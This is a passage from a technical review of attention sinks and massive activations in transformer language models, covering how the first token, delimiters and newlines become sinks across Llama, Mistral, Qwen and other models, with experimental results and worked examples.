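Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on BOS to sliding-window attention, which stops later tokens in a long text from attending to its start. But Barbero and colleagues' models lost their sinks without BOS even though they could always attend to the whole context. A simpler explanation is that Mistral's training contexts almost always began with BOS, though its training data isn't public. Mistral also performs much better without BOS than the small models do. Its loss on 64-token texts was slightly lower without BOS,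 2.39 instead of 2.44, so it must have some substitute, perhaps sinks on delimiters.

BOS also affects how quickly sinks form. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters. After 20 billion tokens, the sink ratio was 36.3% with BOS and 10.3% without it, but after 100 billion tokens it was 76.6% with BOS and 79.9% without. They suggest that BOS makes the first position easier to learn, because the model always makes the same prediction there. Without BOS, the prediction changes with the first word, which interferes with that position becoming a sink.

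A fixed token can become the sink without coming first, but it has to come early. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models trained with the same mask token always inserted at a given position. When the mask was near the beginning, such as at position 2, it became the sink. When it was more than about 16 tokens in, the first token was the sink instead. This makes sense if heads need a sink at every position, since tokens before the mask can't attend to it.

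### Creating and moving sinks

In the Japanese paper *Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of BOS from the effect of coming first with three experiments on Llama 3.2 3B. In the first, they swapped BOS with a token from the middle of the text. BOS had a sink at its new position from layer 1 on. The ordinary word now in first position had no sink in layer 1, but by layer 3 it had both a massive activation and a sink.

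BOS can act as a sink as early as layer 1 because of its embedding. Its key in that layer has a length of 26, against 101 for the average token's key, but its cosine with the average query is 0.52 instead of 0.01. Massive-activation tokens in later layers also have short keys with a favourable direction, but for BOS in layer 1 this combination comes from the embedding table. Llama 2 7B has no sink in layer 1, even on BOS.

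In another experiment, they masked attention to the first token, so the second token could attend only to itself. When they did this in all layers, the sink moved to the second token. That alone would prove little, because the mask makes a sink on the first token impossible. But the sink also moved when they masked only layer 1, even though later layers could still attend to the first token. Masking only layer 2 didn't move it. In Llama 2 7B, where sinks form later, masking only layer 2 did move the sink.

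Finally, they forced a token in the middle of the text to attend only to itself. It developed a massive activation and became a sink, regardless of its position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026), the group's later English paper, repeats the swap and the forced self-attention with more models, on 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens each. The last column comes from texts without BOS.

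| Model | Sink ratio, BOS moved to position 16 | Sink ratio, word now in first position | Sink ratio, position 16 forced to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.0% | 91.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.1% | 88.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63.8% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | – | – | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | – | – | 47.0% |

Without any intervention, the ratio at position 16 was 3.7% in Mistral and below 1% in the others. The first token remains a sink despite the forced token, and its ratio in Llama 3.2 3B fell only from 92.2% to 87.9%. Masking the first token moves the sink, while the other two interventions create an additional one.

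The new sinks look much weaker at a stricter threshold. If a head has to give position 16 more than half of its attention instead of 30%, the ratio in Llama 2 7B drops from 84.0% to 1.0%. This would be expected if two massive-activation tokens have nearly the same key, because they would then split the attention about evenly and neither could get much more than half.

The effect comes from the early layers. Forcing self-attention only in layers 1 to 3 produced 90% to 93% of the full effect in all five models, while forcing it only in middle or late layers produced almost none. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the same basic result. Blocking the eleventh token from attending to earlier ones in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B turned it into a sink.

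### What the early layers detect

These experiments show that a token can become a sink because it attends only to itself, but they don't identify which property of the resulting vector the feed-forward blocks respond to.

One candidate is length. Peng and colleagues use a simplified model in which every value has length 1 and consists of a shared part and an individual part:

vⱼ = αu + √(1 − α²) sⱼ

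Here u is a direction common to all values, and the sⱼ are random directions perpendicular to it. If a token gives share pⱼ of its attention to token j, the expected squared length of its attention output is

α² + (1 − α²) Σⱼ pⱼ²

For the first token, the sum is 1, so the length is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens, the sum is 1/16, and with α = 0.5 the length is only about 0.55. The length is smaller because averaging preserves the shared part while the individual parts cancel.

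The measured differences are smaller. Without BOS, the average length of the first attention block's output in Llama 3.1 8B falls from 0.87 for the first token to 0.82 for the second and 0.63 for the seventeenth. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first two lengths are 1.04 and 1.03. A 1% difference is hardly enough to tell the first token from the second, so the output's direction probably matters more than its length.

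An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They calculated the average attention output μ over many random texts, and then pushed the eleventh token's output o away from it:

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

As λ grew, the token became a dominant sink. Multiplying o itself by λ didn't have this effect. The vectors λo and o′ differ by (λ − 1)μ, so λo still contains a large share of the average output μ, while o′ consists mostly of the token's difference from that average.

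A token seems to become a sink when its attention output is far enough from the average. Li and colleagues instead describe this in terms of variance, because the first token's attention output varies more across random texts than later tokens' outputs do. But a model processes one text at a time and has no access to variance across texts. BOS also becomes a sink when it comes first, even though its output there never varies.

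It is less clear why thousands of different first tokens all end up near the same trigger direction. A component shared by all value vectors wouldn't be enough to explain this, because an average of those vectors would contain it too. Attention heads must therefore normally avoid picking up this component, which they can't do at the first token because it can attend only to itself.

Some evidence for this comes from Llama 2 7B. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that queries and keys in the first attention layer are nearly perpendicular, and concluded that its heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. A later token's output would then contain little of its own value, while the first token's output contains only its own value. After this layer, a flat boundary separates first tokens from all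 others, and a single neuron in the first feed-forward block can distinguish them perfectly. Yona and colleagues didn't find the same behaviour in the first attention layer of the other models they studied, so those models may mark the first token differently.

### Changing the position encoding

In Llama-style models, the first token's massive activation doesn't depend on its position encoding. The rotation that encodes position applies only to queries and keys, and the first token's attention output is Mx under any rotation. The massive activation would therefore form even if the first token were given the fortieth token's rotation.

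Changing the first token's position could still affect how much other tokens attend to it. Kiya and colleagues tested this without BOS by giving the first token's key a random later position. The sink ratio fell from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama 2 7B, from 92.2% to 91.3% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 81.7% to 79.3% in Qwen2 7B. It rose in Pythia-1B and Mistral 7B v0.3. They changed only the key's rotation, not the query's, so the test doesn't rule out every effect of position encoding.

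Unlike Llama-style models, GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes the sink mainly to the vector for position 1 and the first feed-forward block's output for that vector. Their sum has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the total positional signal at the first token. GPT-2's learned query biases then give higher attention scores to keys that contain this signal. Position is therefore directly available in GPT-2's input, whereas Llama-style models have to derive it from the effects of the causal mask.

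### Changes before the sink forms

A sink may have early signs other than the first token's massive activation. Yang and Song treated the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt as one matrix and used its singular values to measure how the tokens' differences are spread over directions. They compared prompts in the same model at the same layer, before a sink had formed, and tried to predict whether one would form in the next layer. Adding the singular values to measurements of current attention raised average precision (maximum 1) from 0.857 to 0.913. The clearest differences between individual prompts appeared two to three layers before the sink.

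In Qwen3, the massive activation appeared at layer 6 whether a prompt's sink formed at layer 3 or layer 7, so it can't have caused the sinks at layer 3. Shi and colleagues likewise observed a sink in Qwen3-4B just before the massive activation.

Yang and Song also changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention. This slightly weakened the sinks in later layers of Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but slightly strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The prediction also worked less reliably on 372 new Qwen3 prompts. These results show that sinks depend on more than a single large value, but they don't identify what marks the first token.

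### Repeated tokens

If early layers detect the first token by its unmixed attention output, they should treat any other token with the same output the same way. Repeating a token can produce such an output without changing the model. In a text that consists only of the word "home", every token has the same value, so the attention-weighted average is that value however the heads distribute their attention.

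Kiya and colleagues used this to test whether a token has to attend to itself or only needs an unmixed output. They built sequences from one repeated token and inserted a different token at the first, second or third position. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at the positions before the different token and faded after it. When the different token came third, for example, the second token divided its attention between itself and the identical first token but still had a massive activation, so an unmixed output is enough.

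The results were similar in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B. But in Mistral 7B v0.3, only 7% to 16% of heads had a sink on the first token of these sequences, and in Pythia-1B fewer than 1% did, so the explanation is incomplete for those two models.

Repeats can also imitate the first token after an ordinary beginning. Suppose that a text starts with five different tokens, followed by n copies of one word, and that each of the five has a logit 2 higher than each copy. The five then receive

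5e² / (5e² + n)

of the last copy's attention. That is 79% with 10 copies but only 3.6% with 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove the general result: as the number of copies grows, the last copy's hidden state approaches the one it would have if it were alone in the text.

They also measured how many repeats it takes for a sink to form:

| Model | Repeats needed | Neurons that create the large values |
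|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 450 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 7310, 8572 |

Oh and colleagues had ranked neurons 7890 and 7310 highest for BOS in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Setting the neurons in the table to zero greatly reduced the length of the hidden states of both BOS and the repeated tokens, so the two share a mechanism.

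However, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" 1,200 times in Llama 2 7B produced no sinks. These are common words, so they are unlikely to be among the 113 tokens that don't become sinks in first position. The proof only covers the limit as the number of repeats grows indefinitely, so 1,200 may be too few for these words. Yona and colleagues leave the cause open.

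## Why newlines and full stops become sinks in some models

In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline gets massive activations and becomes a sink alongside the first token. This doesn't happen on prose in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama 2 result is surprising because a full stop or newline in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so one would expect its hidden state to develop like any other token's.

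### Which tokens become sinks in which models

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups by the tokens that carry massive activations. Two later papers add examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixQuant*, searched for tokens with unusually large values, which cause large rounding errors when a model runs on 4-bit numbers. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, counted sinks in newer models as the models processed long solutions to mathematics problems.

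| Model | Sink or massive-activation tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, MPT | First token only | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | First token only | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | First token, "the", full stop | Chen, Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | First token, first full stop or newline | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| OLMo 7B | First token, first delimiter | Guo and colleagues |
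| Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and", "from" and "of" | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | First token, comma, space | Chen, Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | First token only | Chen, Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BOS only | Guo and colleagues; Wong and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | First token; from 4B upwards, also other tokens in later layers | Wong and colleagues |

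The three sizes of Llama 2 fall into three different groups, and the middle size has the fewest kinds of sink, so one can't infer a model's sinks from its family or number of parameters. Su and colleagues list initial tokens, strong delimiters and words with little meaning as the sinks of causal language models in general, but this list is too broad for several models in the table.

The sources differ on Llama 2 13B, perhaps because they use different criteria. Chen, Liu and colleagues count a token as an outlier if the largest magnitude in its vector is more than 64 times the median of that value across tokens. They apply this test to the inputs to W_down as well as to the hidden states, so a token could pass without having a massive activation in its hidden state.

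For Mistral 7B v0.3, they list a newline, a full stop and "to". This supports the earlier guess that Mistral still predicts text well without BOS because delimiters can replace BOS as sinks. Mistral 7B and Mixtral probably shouldn't count as independent cases. Both have massive activations in dimension 2070, which Sun, Chen and colleagues take as a sign that Mixtral's training started from Mistral 7B.

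Further training or a different input format can also change where a model's massive activations appear. Instruction tuning left the massive activations of the Llama 2 and Mistral models largely unchanged, except in Mixtral, where they disappeared from the newline. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests without BOS. When they added it, the massive activations in Llama 2 7B and 13B stayed in the same places, but some of Mixtral's moved to BOS.

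### How a delimiter can imitate the first token

The first token becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that a delimiter reaches nearly the same state by attending mostly to itself, although it could attend to earlier tokens.

The process starts with the learned gain w in RMSNorm, which makes some normalized vectors longer than others. If x is the normalized vector of a token with hidden state h, its squared length is

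‖x‖² = d · Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ² / Σᵢ hᵢ²

The squared length of the normalized vector is d times a weighted average of the squared gains, with the most weight on coordinates where h is large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of delimiters point in almost the same direction as the gain vector w. These embeddings are therefore large where the gains are large, which makes their normalized vectors unusually long.

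The difference in length depends on how unequal the gains are. If all the gains were equal, every token would have the same length. If 1% of the gains are 10 and the rest are 1, the average squared gain is 1.99 for an embedding unrelated to the gains, while the weighted average for an embedding parallel to w is about 50.7, which makes its vector about five times as long.

Queries and keys grow in proportion to x. If a delimiter's vector is five times as long as usual, its logits toward ordinary tokens are five times as large. Its logit toward itself is 25 times as large, because both the query and the key are longer. Suppose that all of these logits would be 0.2 at the usual length and that 20 tokens come before the delimiter. Its own logit becomes 5 and the others become 1, so it gives itself

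e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20e) ≈ 73%

of its attention. An ordinary token in the same place would give itself about 5%. The rotation that encodes position doesn't interfere, because a token's query and key turn by the same angle. The effect does require the delimiter's query and key to match in the first place. In a head where they point in opposite directions, the extra length would make the delimiter avoid itself.

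A delimiter that attends almost only to itself has an attention output close to Mx, where M is the same matrix that applies to a first token. Across several heads and early blocks, these outputs move the delimiter's hidden state toward the trigger direction, and the step-up block then creates the massive activations.

The forced self-attention experiments by Kiya and colleagues support the second half of this account, that self-attention is enough to create a sink. They do not show that the gains cause delimiters to attend to themselves.

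The account also has to fit Yona and colleagues' finding that heads in the first attention block of Llama 2 7B tend not to attend to the current token. Delimiters would have to be an exception, or separate from other tokens mainly in the second attention block.

The number of earlier tokens should also matter. With 200 earlier tokens instead of 20, the delimiter in the example gives itself only 21% of its attention. Consistent with this, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that the same word or punctuation mark can be an outlier near the start of a text but an ordinary token later. In Mixtral, too, the affected tokens in 4,096-token texts mostly appear early.

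### Why only the first delimiter in Llama 2 7B

Self-attention explains why a full stop can become a sink, but not why the next full stop in the same text doesn't. None of these papers answers this, although some of their results narrow the possible explanations.

Only two attention blocks come before the step-up block in Llama 2 7B, and no token has a massive activation while they run. A later full stop therefore can't be reacting to the massive activation of an earlier one. The two full stops must already differ when they enter the step-up block.

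An experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues suggests that this difference depends on whether another delimiter came earlier. When they put a full stop and a newline in front of each text, outliers appeared only at those two tokens, and not at the text's own first full stop or newline, where one would otherwise have appeared. Two extra tokens barely lengthen the text, so the growing number of earlier tokens can't be the main reason for the difference.

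The position of the earlier delimiter also seems to matter. Adding BOS doesn't prevent the first delimiter from getting massive activations, and when a full stop came first in the experiment, the newline right after it still became an outlier.

One possibility is that a later delimiter gives part of its attention to the earlier one, whose key is also unusually long. In layer 1 this would make no difference for two full stops, because their values are identical and averaging them changes nothing. By layer 2 their values reflect different text, so attending to both would mix them, and the later full stop might miss the trigger direction. However, a newline directly after an initial full stop should face the same problem and still becomes an outlier, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

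Chen, Liu and colleagues used these prefixes to make 4-bit models more accurate. In a text of 2,048 tokens, two outlier tokens caused 94.7% of the rounding error in the output of Llama 2 7B's second layer. A prefix confines the outliers to its own tokens, whose keys and values the model can compute once, store at full precision and reuse for every text. The next table shows perplexity on WikiText with 4-bit weights and activations, before any further training.

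| Tokens in the prefix | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333.52 | 90.02 |
| 1 | 74.37 | 6.12 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 6.22 | 6.43 |
| 4 | – | 5.89 |
| Full-precision model | 5.47 | 5.32 |

Llama 2 7B needs two prefix tokens, which fits its usual two massive-activation tokens per text. One prefix token nearly repairs Mistral 7B, although more kinds of token can become outliers in that model. A single newline at the start apparently prevents most later outliers in Mistral 7B, but a single full stop doesn't in Llama 2 7B. Perplexity measures outlier prevention only indirectly, since it also depends on how the quantization settings adapt to the prefix.

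The prefix has to contain the right tokens. With randomly chosen tokens, perplexity averaged 66.51 in Llama 2 7B and 80.05 in Mistral. Repeating only the most frequent outlier token gave 12.07 and 6.23 respectively, so including both kinds of delimiter helps in Llama 2 7B.

### Low meaning as cheap storage

The mechanism above doesn't explain why training would give delimiters embeddings that lead to self-attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model loses little by using delimiters to store the constants that massive activations provide. Normalization mostly erases the content of a token used this way, which usually matters less for a full stop than for a word like "Paris", whose loss could ruin a later prediction. They add that other tokens may have time in the first few layers to pick up any meaning the delimiter had. In Llama 2 7B, this has to happen within two attention blocks.

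An experiment with OLMo suggests that the token itself matters more than its grammatical role. OLMo, which was trained without a BOS token, forms sinks on the first token and the first delimiter. Guo and colleagues shuffled the words and full stops of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In many heads of a late layer, the first token and the first full stop still shared most of the attention, although the full stop no longer ended a sentence. This shows that the sink doesn't require a sensible sentence, but a test on one short phrase can't establish how strongly the surrounding text affects the sink in general.

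Delimiters also became sinks in the small Bigram-Backcopy task when Guo and colleagues removed BOS from the training sequences. Attention appeared to collect on delimiters and on the trigger characters that tell the model to copy, rather than on the first character. Trigger characters are very informative in this task, so low meaning can't be the only thing that makes a token a suitable sink.

A further objection is that punctuation often carries information. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that punctuation marks can act as local sinks but often also collect context from the tokens before them, so a head can't always use them to get rid of spare attention. A delimiter with massive activations has little room for such context. Turning only the first delimiter into a sink would be a sensible compromise, because the others could still collect context.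 This doesn't establish whether Llama 2 7B uses its later full stops in this way.

The idea that models use tokens with little meaning for storage also doesn't explain why models differ. A full stop carries about as much meaning in Llama 2 13B as in Llama 2 7B, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on it only in the smaller model.

### More code in the training data

Guo and colleagues suggest that models differ because they saw different amounts of computer code in training. In prose, a newline or semicolon usually reveals little about the next word. In code, it can end a line or a statement and so helps to predict what follows. A model trained on a lot of code would then lose useful information by turning delimiters into sinks. They support this with rough figures for three models:

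| Model | Code in training data | Share of training data | Sinks on prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | At most 0.16 trillion tokens | At most 8% | First token, first delimiter |
| OLMo 7B | About 0.41 trillion tokens | About 14% | First token, first delimiter |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 2.6 trillion tokens | About 17% | BOS only |

(The 14% isn't their figure. It follows from the total size of OLMo's training dataset, Dolma, which is about 3 trillion tokens.)

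The hypothesis predicts the right order, but three models are very little evidence. The total amount of code also fits the observed sinks better than the share of code does. OLMo's share is closer to Llama 3.1's than to Llama 2's, yet OLMo has the same kinds of sink as Llama 2 7B.

Differences within model families are a bigger problem for explanations based on training data. Meta trained the three Llama 2 models on the same data, but one has sinks only on the first token, another also has them on the first delimiter, and the third has them on the first token, several delimiters and weak words. Llama 3 8B and 70B also share their training data, but Chen, Liu and colleagues found outliers on commas and spaces only in the 70B model. Something else that differs between these models, such as their size or random starting weights, must matter too. Training data doesn't easily explain GPT-2 either,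 because OpenAI trained it mostly on ordinary web pages, yet its massive activations occur only at the first token. This may have a different cause, since GPT-2's learned position vectors mark the first token directly.

Code Llama allows a more direct comparison because Meta made it by training Llama 2 further on about 500 billion tokens, most of them code. If code makes delimiters too informative to serve as sinks, Code Llama 7B should be less likely than Llama 2 7B to have a second sink. Wong and colleagues counted the sinks that form in the same layer as the first token's sink. The instruction-tuned Code Llama 7B had two per text in both datasets. The base version had one per text in the 30-text dataset and two per text in the 500-text dataset.

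In three of four measurements, training on code didn't remove the second sink. Wong and colleagues don't identify which token this is, but in Llama 2 7B it would normally be a delimiter. The comparison doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a pattern that formed in Llama 2's original training may persist through later training that wouldn't have produced it. Training otherwise identical models from scratch on different shares of code would be a better test.

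By contrast, Wong and colleagues found only one such sink per text in Mathstral, a mathematics model based on Mistral 7B, although Mistral 7B can have sinks on several kinds of delimiter. The later training may have removed the others, but the difference could also come from the type of text or from their stricter criterion. They count a token as a sink only if its hidden state has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the first token.

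### Extra attention without massive activations

Newlines and punctuation can also attract somewhat more attention than other tokens without becoming sinks like those in Llama 2 7B. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports this in Llama 3.2 3B, although the paper addresses a different problem.

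Adler and colleagues were trying to predict how the average hidden state of each vocabulary item changes from layer to layer, using only the average attention between pairs of items. The method worked for several models, but in Llama 3.2 3B the errors rose sharply in one early feed-forward block. Of the 50 vocabulary items whose error increased most, 43 were newlines, punctuation marks or other tokens that occur at clause boundaries, so the team tested whether attention sinks were responsible.

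Each boundary token received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as a content word. But in the massive-activation dimensions, the median magnitude was 0.71 for boundary tokens and 0.73 for content words. Tokens at the beginning or end of a phrase or sentence had values 1.2 to 1.8 times higher in these dimensions, but a massive activation would be hundreds of times higher. Different tokens attended strongly to boundaries and to BOS, so the boundary tokens weren't substituting for the main sink.

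The extra attention is also small compared with a sink's. Suppose BOS takes 80% of a head's attention and 1,000 content words share the rest equally. Each word then gets 0.02%, and a newline with 1.7 times as much gets 0.034%. This is far below the usual 30% threshold, although Adler and colleagues call boundary tokens "local" sink targets.

Adler and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the results for Llama 2 7B, which they didn't test in this way. The median would be a poor test for that model, because if a text contains 200 full stops and newlines and only the first has massive activations, the median delimiter looks ordinary. They also checked whether the values of boundary tokens fell into a high and a low group, and found only one group, but a single massive newline per text might be too rare to show up. For Llama 3.2 3B, though, their result agrees with the other evidence that models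 of the Llama 3 generation with up to 8 billion parameters form strong sinks only at the start of the text.

Guo and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the keys of full stops were more similar to the BOS key than any other token's keys were. The value vectors of full stops were also shorter than those of meaningful words, but longer than BOS's. These similarities evidently aren't enough to produce massive activations. A researcher who sees raised attention to a newline therefore has to check its hidden state for a massive activation before attributing the attention to one.

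### Secondary sinks in the middle layers

In some newer models, newlines become sinks much later in the network. Wong and colleagues call a sink primary if it forms in the same layer as the first token's sink and lasts through most of the model. The delimiter sink in Llama 2 7B is primary. A secondary sink forms in a later layer, usually draws less attention, and may last from 2 to 22 layers.

They found secondary sinks mainly in Alibaba's Qwen models. The following figures are averages over 30 solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, all written by a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning.

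| Model | Primary sinks per text | Secondary sinks per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 | 255 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 1,124 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1 | 3,195 |

Wong and colleagues report the token for some of the secondary sinks in Qwen3 14B. About 20% of these were newlines, 14% were "1" and 10% were "0". These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 150 of the 7,662 secondary sinks they counted in this model, so the true share of newlines could be quite different. Most newlines and digits in a long solution are presumably not sinks, and Wong and colleagues tried to find out what distinguishes the ones that are.

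The study mainly examined DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is based on Qwen2.5. The tokens that later became sinks looked ordinary until a feed-forward block in layer 23 of 48 turned their hidden states toward that of the first token and made them much larger in magnitude. The inputs to this block varied along only a few main directions, and the block mapped each of these to the same output direction. It works much like a step-up block, but in the middle of the network.

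Future sinks differ from other uninformative tokens before layer 23, and the two groups form separate clusters by layer 20. Wong and colleagues replaced the internal vectors of future sinks with those of an average token. This often prevented the sink, and it worked better in later layers. The layers before layer 23 therefore gradually select the tokens, and the feed-forward block in layer 23 makes the selection visible. It remains unclear what the selection depends on.

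The sink draws more attention and lasts longer when this block adds a longer vector. Secondary sinks also tend to form where the first token's sink is weakest, so Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for it. The evidence is only a correlation so far. Researchers could test the idea by weakening the first token's sink and checking whether more secondary sinks form.

They also suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, because Qwen models trained further on mathematics have many more of them. But the mathematics versions also rotate queries and keys faster with position, so the models differ in more than their training data. Ruscio and colleagues had predicted earlier that slower rotation would produce additional sinks. However, Code Llama has slow rotation and no secondary sinks, while Qwen2.5-Math has faster rotation and thousands of them, so rotation speed doesn't explain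 the pattern.

The same measurements help locate the layer where massive activations arise in Llama 3.1 8B, a question left open earlier. In Wong and colleagues' tables, its primary sink appears at layer 2, counting from 1. Guo and colleagues found that removing the feed-forward block of either layer 1 or layer 2 eliminated the first token's unusually large hidden state, while removing any other single layer didn't. Both results agree with Oh and colleagues' finding for Llama 3 8B and are evidence against layer 6, which Shi and colleagues reported.

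## What a stray newline in the prompt changes

In Llama 2 7B, an accidental line break can add an attention sink to a prompt or move an existing one, though in other models it may have no effect. The sentence "Anna bakes fresh bread every Sunday" is useful for testing this because it contains no full stop and none of the words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of", that also become sinks in some models.

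| Model | Change to the sentence | Expected tokens with massive activations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Newline in the middle | First token, newline | Measured |
| Llama 2 7B | Newline before an existing full stop | First token, newline (no longer the full stop) | Deduced, with indirect measurements |
| Llama 2 7B | Newline at the end | First token, newline | Deduced |
| Llama 2 7B | Newline as the first token, no BOS | Newline only | Deduced |
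| Mistral 7B | Newline in the middle | First token, probably the newline | Deduced |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newline in the middle | BOS only | Deduced |

"Measured" means that researchers observed the pattern in other texts, not in this sentence.

### Adding a newline in Llama 2 7B

Sun, Chen and colleagues found two massive activations in Llama 2 7B when a text contained neither a full stop nor a newline, and four when it contained either. A newline after "fresh" should therefore raise the count from two to four. The new pair will probably be smaller than the first token's, as the 802 and 477 were in the earlier example. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) averaged starting tokens and later tokens separately because their activations differ so much in scale.

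Attention is causal, so the newline can't affect any token before it. The tokens after it now have two sinks. In the earlier softmax example, one sink with a logit of 2 took 80% of the attention from 100 ordinary tokens with logits of −4. With two such sinks, each gets about 44%, and the ordinary tokens' combined share falls from 20% to 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a newline could reduce the rest of the sentence's contribution to a head's output. The prompt without a newline is the less typical input for this model, since most texts contain a full stop or a newline.

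If the sentence ends with a full stop, that full stop is already a sink. A newline after "fresh" would become the first delimiter and should take over this role, leaving the count at four. Three of Sun, Chen and colleagues' prompts support this. Each has a newline in the middle and a full stop at the end, such as "Are you cold?\n Grab a jacket." They analyse the latter half of each prompt, which they describe as following the two tokens with massive activations, so the final full stop can't be one of the two. The newline is the obvious candidate. They didn't run the same prompts without the newline, so the shift from the full stop to the newline is a deduction. A newline after the first full stop should make no difference.

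A newline at the end of the sentence matters because the model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state, and researchers often read that position too. If the text has no earlier delimiter, the final newline becomes the sink. From layer 3 until the feed-forward block of layer 31 cancels the massive activations, every block receives a nearly constant vector for this token. The token's queries are therefore almost the same regardless of the rest of the sentence, although it can still collect different values from the other tokens. This can distort measurements at the last position. Deleting the newline makes "Sunday" the last token, which should have an ordinary hidden state. Replacing the newline with a full stop wouldn't help, because the full stop would become the sink.

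### A newline as the first token

Without BOS, a newline in first position should take the role that "Anna" would otherwise have. In the vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the few tokens that didn't take this role were mostly rare characters, so the newline is very unlikely to be one of them. The sentence has no other delimiter, so the count should stay at two.

The most direct evidence that a newline can serve as the sink is an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who replaced the first four tokens of a book with newlines. Llama 2 13B predicted the text almost as well as with the original tokens (perplexity 5.60 instead of 5.40) and still attended strongly to the newlines.

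By Sun, Chen and colleagues' criterion, Llama 2 13B has massive activations only at the start of the text, so the newlines probably mattered because they came first. Each of the four newlines could attend only to identical tokens, so they should all have had the same hidden state and shared the attention, unlike one newline followed by three ordinary tokens. The experiment provides little evidence about a single newline in the middle of a sentence.

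Xiao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 uses several initial tokens as sinks because its training texts had no fixed first token. Meta put BOS at the start of each paragraph before splitting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with a largely random token. This may also explain why a newline can act as a sink when it comes first, since Barbero and colleagues' models needed BOS only if they had always seen it first in training.

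Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.2 1B with sequences of five random tokens and no BOS. In the main text's example, only the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had massive activations. Coordinate 894 of its input to the step-up block was 8.8, while the other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 there. When they fed the block random vectors, it produced massive activations if they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not if they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. A newline would presumably need a similarly high value in coordinate 894 to have massive activations.

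Google's Gemma models are an exception. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only when the prompt began with BOS, so a leading newline probably can't replace BOS in these models. In the Gemma 3 models, massive activations remained without BOS but were much smaller.

### The same newline in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B

In Mistral 7B, a newline doesn't have to be the first delimiter to become a sink, because several delimiters and words with little meaning can have massive activations. In the sentence about Anna, the newline is the only obvious candidate besides the first token. In "Anna went to the bakery", "to" might already be a sink, since Chen, Liu and colleagues list it among this model's outlier tokens. Adding a newline could then create another sink or change which token becomes one. If the newline follows a full stop, both may be sinks.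 There is no published rule for how many early delimiters become sinks, so predictions for a particular prompt are less certain than in Llama 2 7B.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues found that BOS was the only sink in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", despite the two full stops. That example contains no newline, but Wong and colleagues found just one sink per text in long mathematics solutions, which normally contain many line breaks. An added newline is therefore unlikely to create a sink in ordinary prose, though it may get somewhat more attention than a content word, as boundary tokens do in the related Llama 3.2 3B.

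### What the tokenizer does with a newline

The same text can produce different tokens in different models. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B represent each newline as its own byte token, so a blank line is two newline tokens, and a full stop before a newline stays separate. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also have a token for a single newline, but they use one token for a double newline and can merge newlines with punctuation.

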